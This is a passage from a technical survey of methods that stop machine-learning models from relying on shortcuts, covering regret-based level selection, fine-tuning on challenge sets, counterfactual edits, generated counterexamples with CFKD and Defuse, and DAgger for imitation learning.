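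If rare counterexamples fail because ordinary levels outweigh them, a training program could pick them out and use them more often. It needs a way to recognise them without knowing the shortcut. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. In regret-based training, an adversary (another part of the program) chooses a distribution $\Lambda$ of levels on which the agent's average regret is as high as possible. The agent in turn trains to make this maximum as small as possible:

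$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

By their Theorem 2, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under the true goal, on every distribution over the same set of levels. This holds because the agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy could play every level perfectly, and the minimum is zero. A policy within 0.02 of the minimum has an average regret of at most 0.02 even if the adversary always picks the same level. The proxy policy from the example loses more than 0.5 on a distinguishing level, so it is not within 0.02 of the minimum, however rare such levels are in the original mixture.

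The designers must be able to train on distinguishing levels, and the reward must be correct on them, but the designers don't have to know which levels these are or what the proxy is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a reward function may be wrong in these unusual cases. The theorem also covers only the levels the adversary can choose, and it assumes that the adversary finds the worst distribution of them. If the adversary falls short, the guarantee weakens in proportion to its error.

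The experiments used two adversaries. One sampled levels from the ordinary mixture and kept those with the highest estimated regret for further training. The other also made small random edits to the levels it had kept. To estimate regret, both subtracted the agent's current average return on a level from the best return it had ever achieved there. For comparison, the researchers ran versions that calculated the best possible return exactly, which is feasible only in simple games.

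In the corner game, every regret-based method led to the intended rule at a share of 1%, whereas the standard method needed about 10%. The editing adversary with exact calculation succeeded in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. With the ordinary estimate of regret, the same adversary did worse than the standard method in the keys-and-chests game. Chests are scarce on that game's distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely gets a high return by chance. The best recorded return therefore stays low, and the estimate understates regret on the levels where it is large.

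Most of these methods failed when distinguishing levels fell below some share of the mixture, because an adversary can't reuse a level it has never sampled. According to the theorem, an ideal adversary would not fail this way. In the main experiments, the edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, the agent learned the intended rule even from a mixture with no distinguishing levels.

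### Small doses for finished models

The agents in these games never had to give up a rule they had already learned. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) first trained a model for a language task on an ordinary dataset. They measured its accuracy on the ordinary test and on a challenge set, where it did worse. They then fine-tuned the trained model on a small number of examples from the challenge set, keeping the rest for testing, and stopped when accuracy on separate ordinary data had not improved for five passes. Finally, they repeated both tests.

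If the model now does well on both tests, it was capable of handling the challenge cases, but the original data contained too few of them. If neither score changes, Liu and colleagues conclude that the model itself has a weakness, since exposure to the right kind of example didn't help. If the ordinary score falls, the challenge examples conflict with the original data, perhaps because they have a different mix of labels or contain a shortcut of their own.

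Liu and colleagues tried this with two models for natural language inference and two for reading comprehension. The reading comprehension models answered questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a popular dataset.

| Challenge set | What was different | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | Gap almost closed, ordinary score kept |
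| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Gap almost closed, ordinary score kept |
| Spelling errors | Misspelt words | Little change in either score |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Little change in either score |
| Numerical reasoning | Sentences about quantities | Gap closed, ordinary score fell |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | Gap partly closed, ordinary score fell |

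On word overlap and negation, 100 examples were enough to close more than 90% of the gap for one of the models. That is less than 0.03% of its original training set, a far smaller share than in the games. But the percentages aren't comparable, because this model was fine-tuned only on challenge examples, with no ordinary examples to outweigh them.

A closed gap is weaker evidence of a repair than it may seem. Every example in the word-overlap set ended with the same four-word phrase, so a model could close the gap by learning to ignore that phrase while still relying on shared words in other sentences.

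The unchanged scores are also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues let one model read individual letters, and it still didn't improve much on misspelt text, so unfamiliar words were not the only problem. In the length test, the same architecture started only 2.5 points below its ordinary score, which left little to repair.

The result for numerical reasoning was suspicious because 100 examples are unlikely to teach a model arithmetic. The researchers found that three simple rules correctly answered more than 80% of the set. For example, 35% of the second sentences contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those neither followed from the first sentence nor contradicted it. Fine-tuning had probably taught the models these patterns, which don't hold in the ordinary data.

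In reading comprehension, fine-tuning on 400 counterexamples closed over 60% of the gap between one model's scores on ordinary and misleading passages, but its ordinary score dropped by 7%. The misleading sentence always came last, so the model may have improved by learning to ignore the end of the passage.

Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested this explanation by shuffling the sentences in each passage. They also compared three ways of choosing the fine-tuning examples: 700 at random, 700 that all contained a misleading sentence, or the 500 on which the model's score varied most during a trial training run.

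| Fine-tuning examples | Misleading sentence last | Sentences shuffled | Ordinary SQuAD | TriviaQA (different questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 61.6% | 78.5% | 42.4% |
| 700 random | 74.6% | 67.0% | 76.4% | 40.5% |
| 700 misleading | 75.4% | 68.3% | 75.5% | 38.2% |
| 500 most variable | 76.9% | 68.2% | 75.8% | 39.6% |

With random examples, the gain was 11.0 points when the misleading sentence came last and 5.4 when the order was shuffled, so about half of the improvement seems to depend on position. The proportion was similar with the 500 variable examples, where the gains were 13.3 and 6.6 points.

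Those 500 examples gave the best score on the original challenge set, which suggests that careful selection can make up for a smaller number. But Chen and Tanrikulu don't say they kept the fine-tuning examples out of the test, and the set has only 1,787 examples, so some of the gain could come from testing the model on examples it had just trained on. They also claim that their selection damaged ordinary performance less than random selection did, but their figures for SQuAD and TriviaQA show slightly more damage.

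More examples of the same kind may add almost nothing. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model to judge whether statements agree with a table of facts, such as an album's length and release date. Its accuracy was 74.9% on the ordinary test but only 51.5% on statements altered so that the correct answer flipped. Fine-tuning on 100 altered examples raised accuracy on the flipped cases to 57.9%, and fine-tuning on 300 raised it to 57.5%. Accuracy on the ordinary test fell to 67.4% with 100 examples and 67.2% with 300.

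The model did much better on altered versions of statements from its own training data, where its accuracy on flipped cases rose from 53.9% to 79.3% with the first 100 examples. Most of what it learned evidently didn't carry over to new statements. The pattern was similar when the researchers altered the tables instead of the statements. Accuracy on flipped cases rose from 44.0% to 50.4% with 100 examples and 52.1% with 300, while the ordinary score fell from 74.9% to 69.7% and then 67.3%.

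### Minimal pairs

In several of these challenge sets, the counterexamples had something in common besides the error they were meant to correct. A minimal pair avoids this by matching an example with a copy edited only as much as needed to change the correct label. Researchers call a training set extended with such copies counterfactually augmented data.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired online workers to edit film reviews so that their sentiment changed from negative to positive or the reverse. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "highly fascinating and thoroughly captivating" to "highly expected and thoroughly mind numbing".

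Suppose most horror films in the original data have bad reviews, so a model learns to treat the word "horror" as negative. After editing, every negative review that mentions horror has a positive copy that also mentions it. The word is then equally common under both labels, so it can't help the model predict either one. The same is true of anything else the editors leave unchanged, so nobody has to know beforehand which features the model uses as shortcuts.

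The training set had 1,707 original reviews and the same number of edited ones. Kaushik and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, on one or both:

| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

Training on both original and edited reviews removed the weakness without lowering the score on original reviews. But the combined set was twice as large, which probably explains some of the improvement. The network trained only on edited reviews did badly on the originals, which suggests the edited reviews had regularities of their own.

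The team also collected edits for natural language inference. A network that saw only the second sentence got 69% of the original pairs right. Section 1's second-sentence classifier showed the same shortcut to a lesser degree on another dataset. When the network was trained on the second sentences of the combined set, it did hardly better than guessing, so the edits had removed most of this shortcut. Each edit took a worker four to five minutes, and payments for the whole study totaled $10,778.

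To judge whether this effort is worthwhile, we have to compare edited examples with the same number of new ordinary ones. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) made that comparison for natural language inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. Adding edited examples improved accuracy on text from other sources, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples. The improvement coincided with a greater variety of word sequences in the training data. On some challenge examples, the edited data made models less reliable. Huang and colleagues concluded that edits collected in this way had no obvious value for training if they take as long to write as new examples, but they recommend them for testing.

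### Narrow edits can teach a new shortcut

Joshi and He (2021) argue in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that a minimal pair makes every unedited feature look irrelevant, including features that matter. For example, an editor can make the statement "The two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Only the verb differs, so a model trained on many such pairs may learn to look at verbs and ignore everything else. It would then miss the error if an editor changed "two children" to "three children".

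One analysis uses a linear model with two groups of true features and one group of shortcut features. If editors change only the first group when they flip a label, the second group becomes equally common under both labels, just like the shortcut. The model then gives both zero weight, so it loses part of the intended rule along with the shortcut.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much information the edited group carries. In their setting, the true features together are as informative as the shortcut. Suppose the edited group supplies a quarter of the true features' strength, measured by the squared distance between the averages of the two classes. We can compare each model with an ideal one that uses all the true features and no shortcut, on test data where the shortcut carries no information. The mean squared difference in output is about 0.17 for a model trained without edits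 and 0.30 for one trained with these incomplete edits. It would be zero if the editors had changed both groups. (Joshi and He put the break-even point at about 77% of the strength. A direct calculation from their definitions gives 50%, but on either figure, edits that cover only a small part of the true features do harm.)

They then sorted the edits that Kaushik and colleagues had collected by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples. The table gives accuracy on test cases made with different types of edit.

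| Training data | Single words replaced | Words inserted | Quantities changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Single words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions made the model better at insertions but 14 points worse at negation than a model that had seen no edits. Training on whole-phrase replacements did less harm, probably because this category includes many kinds of change. Results varied by up to five points between random seeds, so the smaller differences in the table are unreliable.

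The damage was much smaller on a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where training on single-word edits even improved accuracy on changed quantities, from 61.0% to 70.8%. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited, because models trained on edits alone did no better than guessing. The unedited examples may have kept the other true features useful, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

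Editors can also introduce a shortcut directly. If they usually turn a true statement into a false one by adding "not", then "not" starts to predict the label. Joshi and He found that the inference edits strengthened two existing shortcuts, one based on negation and one on words shared between the sentences.

In the clearest comparison of number and variety, Joshi and He kept the training set's size fixed and increased the number of edit types. Accuracy on a different inference dataset rose as they added types. When they increased the amount of edited data instead, its advantage over ordinary data levelled off, perhaps because the later edits were mostly of types the model had already seen.

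One response is to allow more than minimal changes. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write looser versions of film reviews, with the opposite sentiment and more varied wording. Training on these versions improved accuracy on similar reviews and on text from other sources, and in some settings it worked better than training on edits people had made by hand. Looser edits give less control than minimal pairs, because words that don't determine the sentiment can change along with the label.

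Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide more recent evidence on variety. They tested one agent from each training setting on 122 versions of a maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. The agent found the cheese in more positions when distinguishing levels had been more common in training or a better adversary had chosen them. At intermediate settings it succeeded in some positions and failed in others, so an agent that passes a test with one new cheese position may still fail with another.

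## How are counterexamples found when the error is unknown?

The researchers who built the challenge sets in the previous section knew, or had guessed, what their models got wrong. The regret-based adversary worked without a guess, but it relied on a reward that was correct on every level, and an image classifier has no such reward. The classifier's developers usually have a model that does well on the ordinary test, a vague worry that it relies on shortcuts, and limited access to an expert. They can look for counterexamples in the data they already have, or generate new cases.

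### Searching existing data

The radiologist noticed the chest drains by looking for what the network's mistakes had in common. Slice discovery automates this by searching for slices, or groups of cases that share some property, in which errors are concentrated. Domino, a 2022 method, uses a model trained on images and captions together to convert each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar images get similar embeddings. Domino groups test images by their embedding, their correct label and the classifier's answer, so that failures of the same kind tend to end up together. Captions have embeddings too, so Domino can also suggest a description of a group by finding a phrase whose embedding is close to the group's.

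Delzer and Bender tried a related program called SpRAy. For each image, SpRAy computes a heatmap of the parts that contributed most to the network's answer, then clusters the heatmaps. If one cluster highlights mouths and another highlights a watermark, the developer learns that the network uses two rules and which images it applies each one to. On four of the nine datasets in their study, SpRAy never separated the images well enough to be useful. On some of the others, it needed a lot of tuning by people who already knew what the shortcut was. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without this knowledge would have got the same results.

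Slice discovery needs labelled failures, whereas active learning starts from unlabelled data and selects cases for a person to label. One common rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the cases where the model's probability is closest to one half. This would help a little with the two-feature model from earlier. The model was slightly less sure about the counterexample, which had a logit of −4, than about an ordinary positive example, which had a logit of 5, because the true feature partly offset the shortcut. Uncertainty sampling is least useful when the model relies entirely on the shortcut. If the true feature had a weight of zero, both logits would be the same size, and the rule would not favour the counterexample. In real collections, the rule would also pick blurred and ambiguous pictures, which would use up much of the labelling budget.

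Another way to choose examples is to train several models and request labels for the examples on which they disagree. This can work if at least one model has learned a different rule, but if they all learned the same shortcut, they will agree on the wrong answer. Searching a collection also can't find an image of a cow on a beach if the collection doesn't contain one.

### Generating scenes and keeping the failures

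Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, found counterexamples with a program that pastes cars onto pictures of roads. The program chooses fourteen settings for each picture, including the background, the brightness, and the number and positions of the cars. It creates the picture from these settings and runs a detector, a network that draws boxes around cars. It then compares the boxes with where it put the cars, so nobody has to label the pictures. If fewer than 75% of the boxes match a car, or the detector finds fewer than 75% of the cars, the program saves the picture as a failure.

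The researchers trained the detector on 1,500 random pictures. On 750 more, its precision (the share of boxes that matched a car) and its recall (the share of cars found) were both above 98%. Random sampling still turned up about one failure in every hundred pictures. They collected 1,500 failures, added half of them to the training set and tested on the other half:

| Training data | Precision on saved failures | Recall on saved failures |
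|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 62% | 74% |
| With cropped, flipped and blurred versions | 69% | 81% |
| With 750 failures | 76% | 87% |

The middle row is the right comparison. The researchers chose the test pictures because the original detector failed on them, so almost any retrained detector would outperform it there.

A failure found in this way may be a random error rather than the result of a shortcut. To look for patterns, Dreossi and colleagues recorded the failures in an error table, with one row per failure and one column per property, such as car model, surroundings, brightness and position. For properties without a natural order, they looked for the most common combinations. In a table of 500 failures, 13 showed a forest road with one white car driving away from the camera and the other cars facing it. They concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest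 roads. But an error table contains only failures, so a combination may be common in it just because the generator produces it often. To rule that out, we'd need to know how often the detector succeeded on the same combination.

For numerical properties, the paper computes the direction in which the failures vary most, but it interprets this direction in two opposite ways. By its definition, a property with a large component in this direction hardly matters, because the detector fails whatever the property's value is. In its example, it takes large components for position and brightness to mean that the detector is sensitive to them.

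The tables still helped find more failures. When the researchers restricted the generator to settings that stood out in the table, 10,000 tries produced 329 failures, compared with 103 for random sampling. Much of this gain didn't require a table, though, since a sampler that spreads its choices evenly over the settings found 287. Retraining on 250 pictures from the guided search worked almost as well as retraining on 750 random failures.

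Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the whole cycle. The first round of searching took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. Precision and recall on ordinary pictures stayed above 98% throughout. They regard the increasing search time as an informal sign that the detector has become more trustworthy. That is reasonable for pictures this generator can produce, but the generator has only 35 backgrounds and 36 car models, and the experiments included no real photographs.

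### Searching around the training images

Few tasks come with a program that can draw labelled scenes. *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) instead uses a variational autoencoder, a generative model that learns from the training images. Its encoder compresses an image to 10 or 15 numbers, called the latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. Small changes to the code produce small but meaningful changes in the image, such as a thinner stroke in a handwritten digit.

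Defuse encodes each training image, adds a little random noise to the code, decodes the result and runs the classifier on it. If the predicted label differs from the original image's label, Defuse saves the new image as a possible failure. It then clusters the codes of the saved images. One cluster contained thin 6s that the classifier had classified as 1s.

Next, people look at ten images from each cluster, with five workers labelling each image. If the majority label differs from the classifier's answer on more than half of the images, the cluster counts as a real failure, and its most common label becomes the label for everything Defuse generates from that cluster. The last step is to fine-tune the classifier on the loss

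$$L(D) + \lambda L(D_f),$$

where $D$ is the original training data, $D_f$ the generated failures and $\lambda$ the weight given to them. Keeping $D$ in the loss discourages the repair from damaging what already worked.

| Dataset | Failing clusters | Accuracy on failing clusters, before and after | Ordinary accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19 | 29.1% → 96.4% | 98.3% → 99.1% |
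| House numbers | 6 | 31.2% → 99.9% | 93.2% → 92.8% |
| German traffic signs | 8 | 27.8% → 85.6% | 98.7% → 97.7% |

Defuse generated 256 fine-tuning images per cluster, so six cluster labels for the house numbers supplied 1,536 training images. When Slack and colleagues instead fine-tuned on the individually labelled failures, without generating more from the clusters, accuracy on the failing clusters reached only 58.3% for the digits and 65.4% for the house numbers. But the test images came from the same clusters as the fine-tuning images, so Defuse's high scores show only that the classifier learned these styles of digit. It may still fail on styles that the search never reached.

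### Altering an image until the classifier changes its answer

Defuse adds noise in random directions. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Bender and colleagues developed, uses the classifier itself to decide how to change an image. In one of their datasets, they pasted a copyright mark onto photographs of celebrities and made it bolder on most of the smiling ones. A classifier trained to recognise smiles learned to look at the mark. CFKD corrects it as follows:

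1. It takes a training photograph, for example of an unsmiling person with a faint mark, and sets the other label, "smiling", as the target.
2. A program gradually alters the photograph until the classifier gives the target label. The changes pass through a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, so that the result still looks like a photograph.
3. A teacher compares the two versions and decides whether the person is now smiling. If so, the classifier responded to the right feature, and CFKD discards the altered image. If the mouth is the same and only the mark has become bolder, the altered image goes into the training set with its original label, "not smiling".
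4. The classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle can start again.

(The paper's text also adds images on which the true class did change, with the new label, but its algorithm and the later work leave them out.)

An image that the teacher rejects in step 3 is a counterexample by definition, because the shortcut has changed and the correct answer hasn't. The two-feature model shows why the search tends to find such images. Suppose the true feature has a weight of 0.5 and the shortcut has a weight of 1.5. To make the logit negative for an ordinary positive example, (1, 3), by changing one feature, the search must lower either the shortcut from 3 to below −1/3, a change of about 3.3, or the true feature from 1 to below −9, a change of 10. The smallest edit therefore changes the shortcut and produces a positive example with a negative shortcut value. If training reverses the two weights,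 the smallest edit lowers the true feature from 1 to below −1, and the teacher will agree that the class has changed.

As the repair succeeds, the teacher should agree with the model on a larger share of the altered images. Bender and colleagues call this share the feedback accuracy and use it to choose between versions of the model. Unlike ordinary validation accuracy, it doesn't reward a model for using a shortcut that also holds in the validation data.

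They tested CFKD on five datasets:

| Dataset | Intended rule | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Facial expression | Boldness of the copyright mark |
| Blond | Hair colour | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer cells in a tissue sample | Colour tint, which differs between hospitals |
| Follicles | Cell layers around a rat's egg cell | Size of the follicle |

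In the main experiments, the first four datasets had 1,000 images each, with a correlation of 0.96 between shortcut and label. The follicle images came from an industrial project, and their correlation arose naturally because follicles get bigger as they mature.

The teacher in most of these experiments was an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation. Bender and colleagues compared it with three other teachers on Squares, using a weaker correlation of 0.6. One was a person who saw each pair of images and kept or discarded the altered one. Another was a program that checked whether the change fell inside a mask of the relevant part of the image. The third decided at random. After one round, the oracle had improved the classifier most, but the person and the mask program also helped. The random teacher reduced the classifier's performance to chance, so the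 extra images alone cannot explain the improvement.

The main results are hard to apply in practice because they depend on an oracle. A team with enough shortcut-free data to train an oracle could train the classifier on that data directly. The experiments show what CFKD can do with a very good teacher, but the only test with a human teacher used a task that anybody can do at a glance.

When the correlation is 1, the shortcut and the correct label coincide in every training image, so methods that give more weight to rare groups have no counterexamples to weight. Bender and colleagues tested CFKD in this setting on two datasets, Squares and Smiling, and it worked on both. The training data can't determine whether the model should use the shortcut or the intended feature, so the teacher has to supply that information. The generator also has to produce combinations of features that never occurred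 in training, which is probably easier when the feature to change is a background's brightness or a mark's boldness than when it is a person's gender.

CFKD also improved classifiers when the shortcut and the label were uncorrelated. Bender and colleagues suggest that the teacher was correcting other, unknown shortcuts. The teacher may also have passed on general knowledge of the task. If so, some of the gain in the main experiments was also unrelated to the shortcut.

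### A comparison of repair methods

Average accuracy can be high even when a repair has not helped one group, and Bender and colleagues reported only the average over the four combinations of label and shortcut. Delzer and Bender used the same five datasets and also measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations. They made two versions of every dataset except Follicles. In the symmetric version, both labels had a rare group that contradicted the shortcut, and in the asymmetric version, only one label did. Each rare group had 8 training images and 2 validation images.

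The table compares CFKD with several methods that need to know which images contain the shortcut, giving accuracy on the worst group in percent. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO trains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with a high loss. RR-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the shortcut, and penalises the network if moving along that direction changes its answer.

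| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 65.4 | 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
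| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

CFKD had the best worst-group accuracy in four of the nine cases and the best average accuracy in six. It beat both reweighting methods, DFR and Group DRO, on every version of the squares and celebrity datasets. On the cancer images it did worse than Group DRO on both versions. On the asymmetric version, worst-group accuracy was 42.1% without any repair and 36.2% with CFKD, but the average stayed at 75.4% and so didn't show the drop.

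The conditions favoured CFKD in some ways and the other methods in others. The other methods were given the true group of every image, which a real team would rarely have, while CFKD had its oracle. DFR normally retrains on fresh data, but here it reused training images, and only 32 of them on every dataset except Follicles. The settings for Group DRO and RR-ClArC were chosen with two validation images per rare group. With hundreds of counterexamples, the reweighting methods would probably do much better, as they have in earlier studies.

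Delzer and Bender also co-wrote the CFKD paper whose results they were checking, so the comparison isn't an independent replication. Still, they published the case where their own method did harm.

### Fewer decisions for the teacher

CFKD is slow. The generator in these experiments makes roughly one altered image every 50 seconds, so making four versions of each of 1,000 images would take more than two days. Someone then has to judge 4,000 pairs. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) reduces both the generation time and the judging work by editing an image's embedding instead of searching for a suitable change pixel by pixel.

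They take a large pretrained image model, which they leave unchanged, and divide its embedding space into separate directions. One may correspond to hair colour and another to make-up. Suppose a linear classifier gives an image with embedding $z$ the score $w \cdot z$, where the sign determines the answer. To reverse the answer by moving only along direction $v$, they compute

$$z' = z - \frac{2\,(w \cdot z)}{w \cdot v}\,v.$$

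Multiplying both sides by $w$ gives $w \cdot z' = -\,w \cdot z$, so the new score is the negative of the old one. A diffusion model then turns $z'$ into an image. Each edit takes one calculation, and the method produces about 64 images a second on Squares and 12 on the celebrity photographs.

Every image edited along the same direction should show the same kind of change, so the teacher can judge each direction once instead of judging every image. With 50 directions, three classifiers and 20 altered images per direction for each classifier, this reduces the number of decisions from 3,000 (50 × 3 × 20) to 50.

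Repairs with the fast generator were slightly weaker. On Squares, CFKD with the slow generator closed 89% of the gap between the classifier's average group accuracy and 100%, and the fast one closed 83% when labels helped define the directions, or 76% when they didn't. On Blond, the figures were 23% and 20%. Its edits were also less reliable. On the celebrity photographs, 42% of them both changed the classifier's answer and made a real change to the content, as judged by another network, compared with 92% of the slow generator's.

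Judging a whole direction at once is risky if the teacher misunderstands what the direction changes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), which extends the method, gives an example from a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. The extended method ranks thousands of ready-made directions by how often an edit along them reverses the classifier's answer. An automatic labelling program had named one of the top directions "bin", which sounds like a shortcut, but the edited images showed that it changed the body of the railway car, which is legitimate evidence. Another, named "tracks", was a view down a receding track, which was a shortcut. One round of CFKD on this direction raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The gain is small because the classifier was already good, but the teacher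 had to make only one decision about that direction.

### What the generator can produce and what the teacher knows

Methods that generate cases can find an error only if their generator can produce an image that exposes it. Bender and colleagues measured how much the choice of generator matters by running CFKD with four of them. On Camelyon17, their own generator raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, while one of the others left it unchanged and two lowered it. On Smiling, however, one of the other three did almost as well as theirs (79.4% against 79.6%). A developer who tried CFKD with the wrong generator could easily conclude that the classifier had no shortcut to correct.

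The generator usually learns from the same biased data as the classifier. Defuse is also designed to stay close to its training images so that the altered images will probably keep their labels. That works for unusual handwriting, but if all the cows in the training set stand on grass, adding a little noise is unlikely to produce an image of a cow on a beach.

The teacher has to know the right answer in exactly the cases that are difficult for the model. Slack and colleagues labelled the clusters of German traffic signs themselves, because they couldn't expect ordinary workers to know 43 kinds of sign. Workers disagreed even about familiar images such as house numbers. On average, 83% of them chose the majority label for house numbers outside the failing clusters, but only 67% did so for those inside. Some of the images in the failing clusters may have no clear right answer. If so, the classifier's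 99.9% accuracy on those clusters after fine-tuning partly measures how well it learned the workers' guesses.

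## Why train a model on its own mistakes?

Dreossi and colleagues needed a picture generator to find scenes that their car detector got wrong. A model that acts step by step can produce such cases by itself, because each action changes what it sees next. Suppose a program learns to drive by copying a person who always keeps to the middle of the road. None of its training examples shows the road from the edge, so if the program drifts there, it is more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it further from what the driver demonstrated.

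One remedy is to let the program drive and, when it ends up on the verge, ask the person what it should do from there. The answers are on-policy data, since the situations come from the program's own driving.

### How small slips add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare the worst cases with and without this remedy. An episode lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy. Plain imitation trains only on situations the expert visited. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a share $\varepsilon$ of those situations, then

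$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The learner has $T$ chances to make a mistake, each with probability about $\varepsilon$, and one mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps can reach about $\varepsilon T^2$. Imitation does this badly on some tasks, so nobody can prove a better bound from these assumptions.

Now suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in a share $\varepsilon$ of the situations it reaches itself. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In this case,

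$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

If the expert can recover from a wrong action within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$. If the action is irreversible, like driving off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first.

For example, take a learner that slips on 1% of steps in a 100-step episode. If it never recovers, step $t$ is wrong unless every step up to then was right, so the expected number of wrong steps is

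$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right) \approx 37.$$

A learner that slips on 1% of steps but recovers at once makes an average of only 100 × 0.01 = 1 wrong step in 100. If it never recovers, the average grows roughly as $T^2$, where $T$ is the number of steps, and this is easier to see with a slip rate of 0.1%. The learner then makes an average of 4.9 wrong steps in 100 and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

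### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and colleagues call their method DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert performs the task. The program records each situation with the expert's action and trains a first policy on these pairs.
2. The current policy performs the task, and the program records every situation it gets into.
3. The expert says what it would have done in each of those situations. These answers become the labels, whatever the policy actually did.
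4. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 and finally keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In step 2, the expert can also take over at random for some share of the time steps, as long as that share shrinks towards zero. This helps early on, when the policy is so bad that it mostly reaches situations a better policy never would.

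After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies satisfies the second bound, up to a constant. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. It may be larger than the error on the expert's situations alone, because the learner encounters more varied ones. A model too simple to imitate the expert in all of them gets a weak guarantee. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which can be true for a linear model but isn't for a deep network.

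The experiments used linear models. In a kart-racing game, a person demonstrated how to steer on a track floating in space. Extra laps of demonstration didn't make the imitating program fall off less often, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the program almost never fell off after five rounds, and never fell off after 15.

In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator often got stuck against an obstacle, a position it had never seen in training, and more demonstrations didn't help. DAgger collected labels for that position. Its best version travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250. That version let the expert take over fairly often at first, but the simplest version did nearly as well (2,980), even though many of its early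 examples showed Mario stuck in the same place.

### Can plain imitation avoid the penalty?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain imitation, also called behavior cloning, can often avoid the $T^2$ penalty without new labels. They train on the expert's demonstrations with the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. Language models already train on this loss.

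Suppose the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and $R$, there are $n$ demonstrations, and the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert's. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

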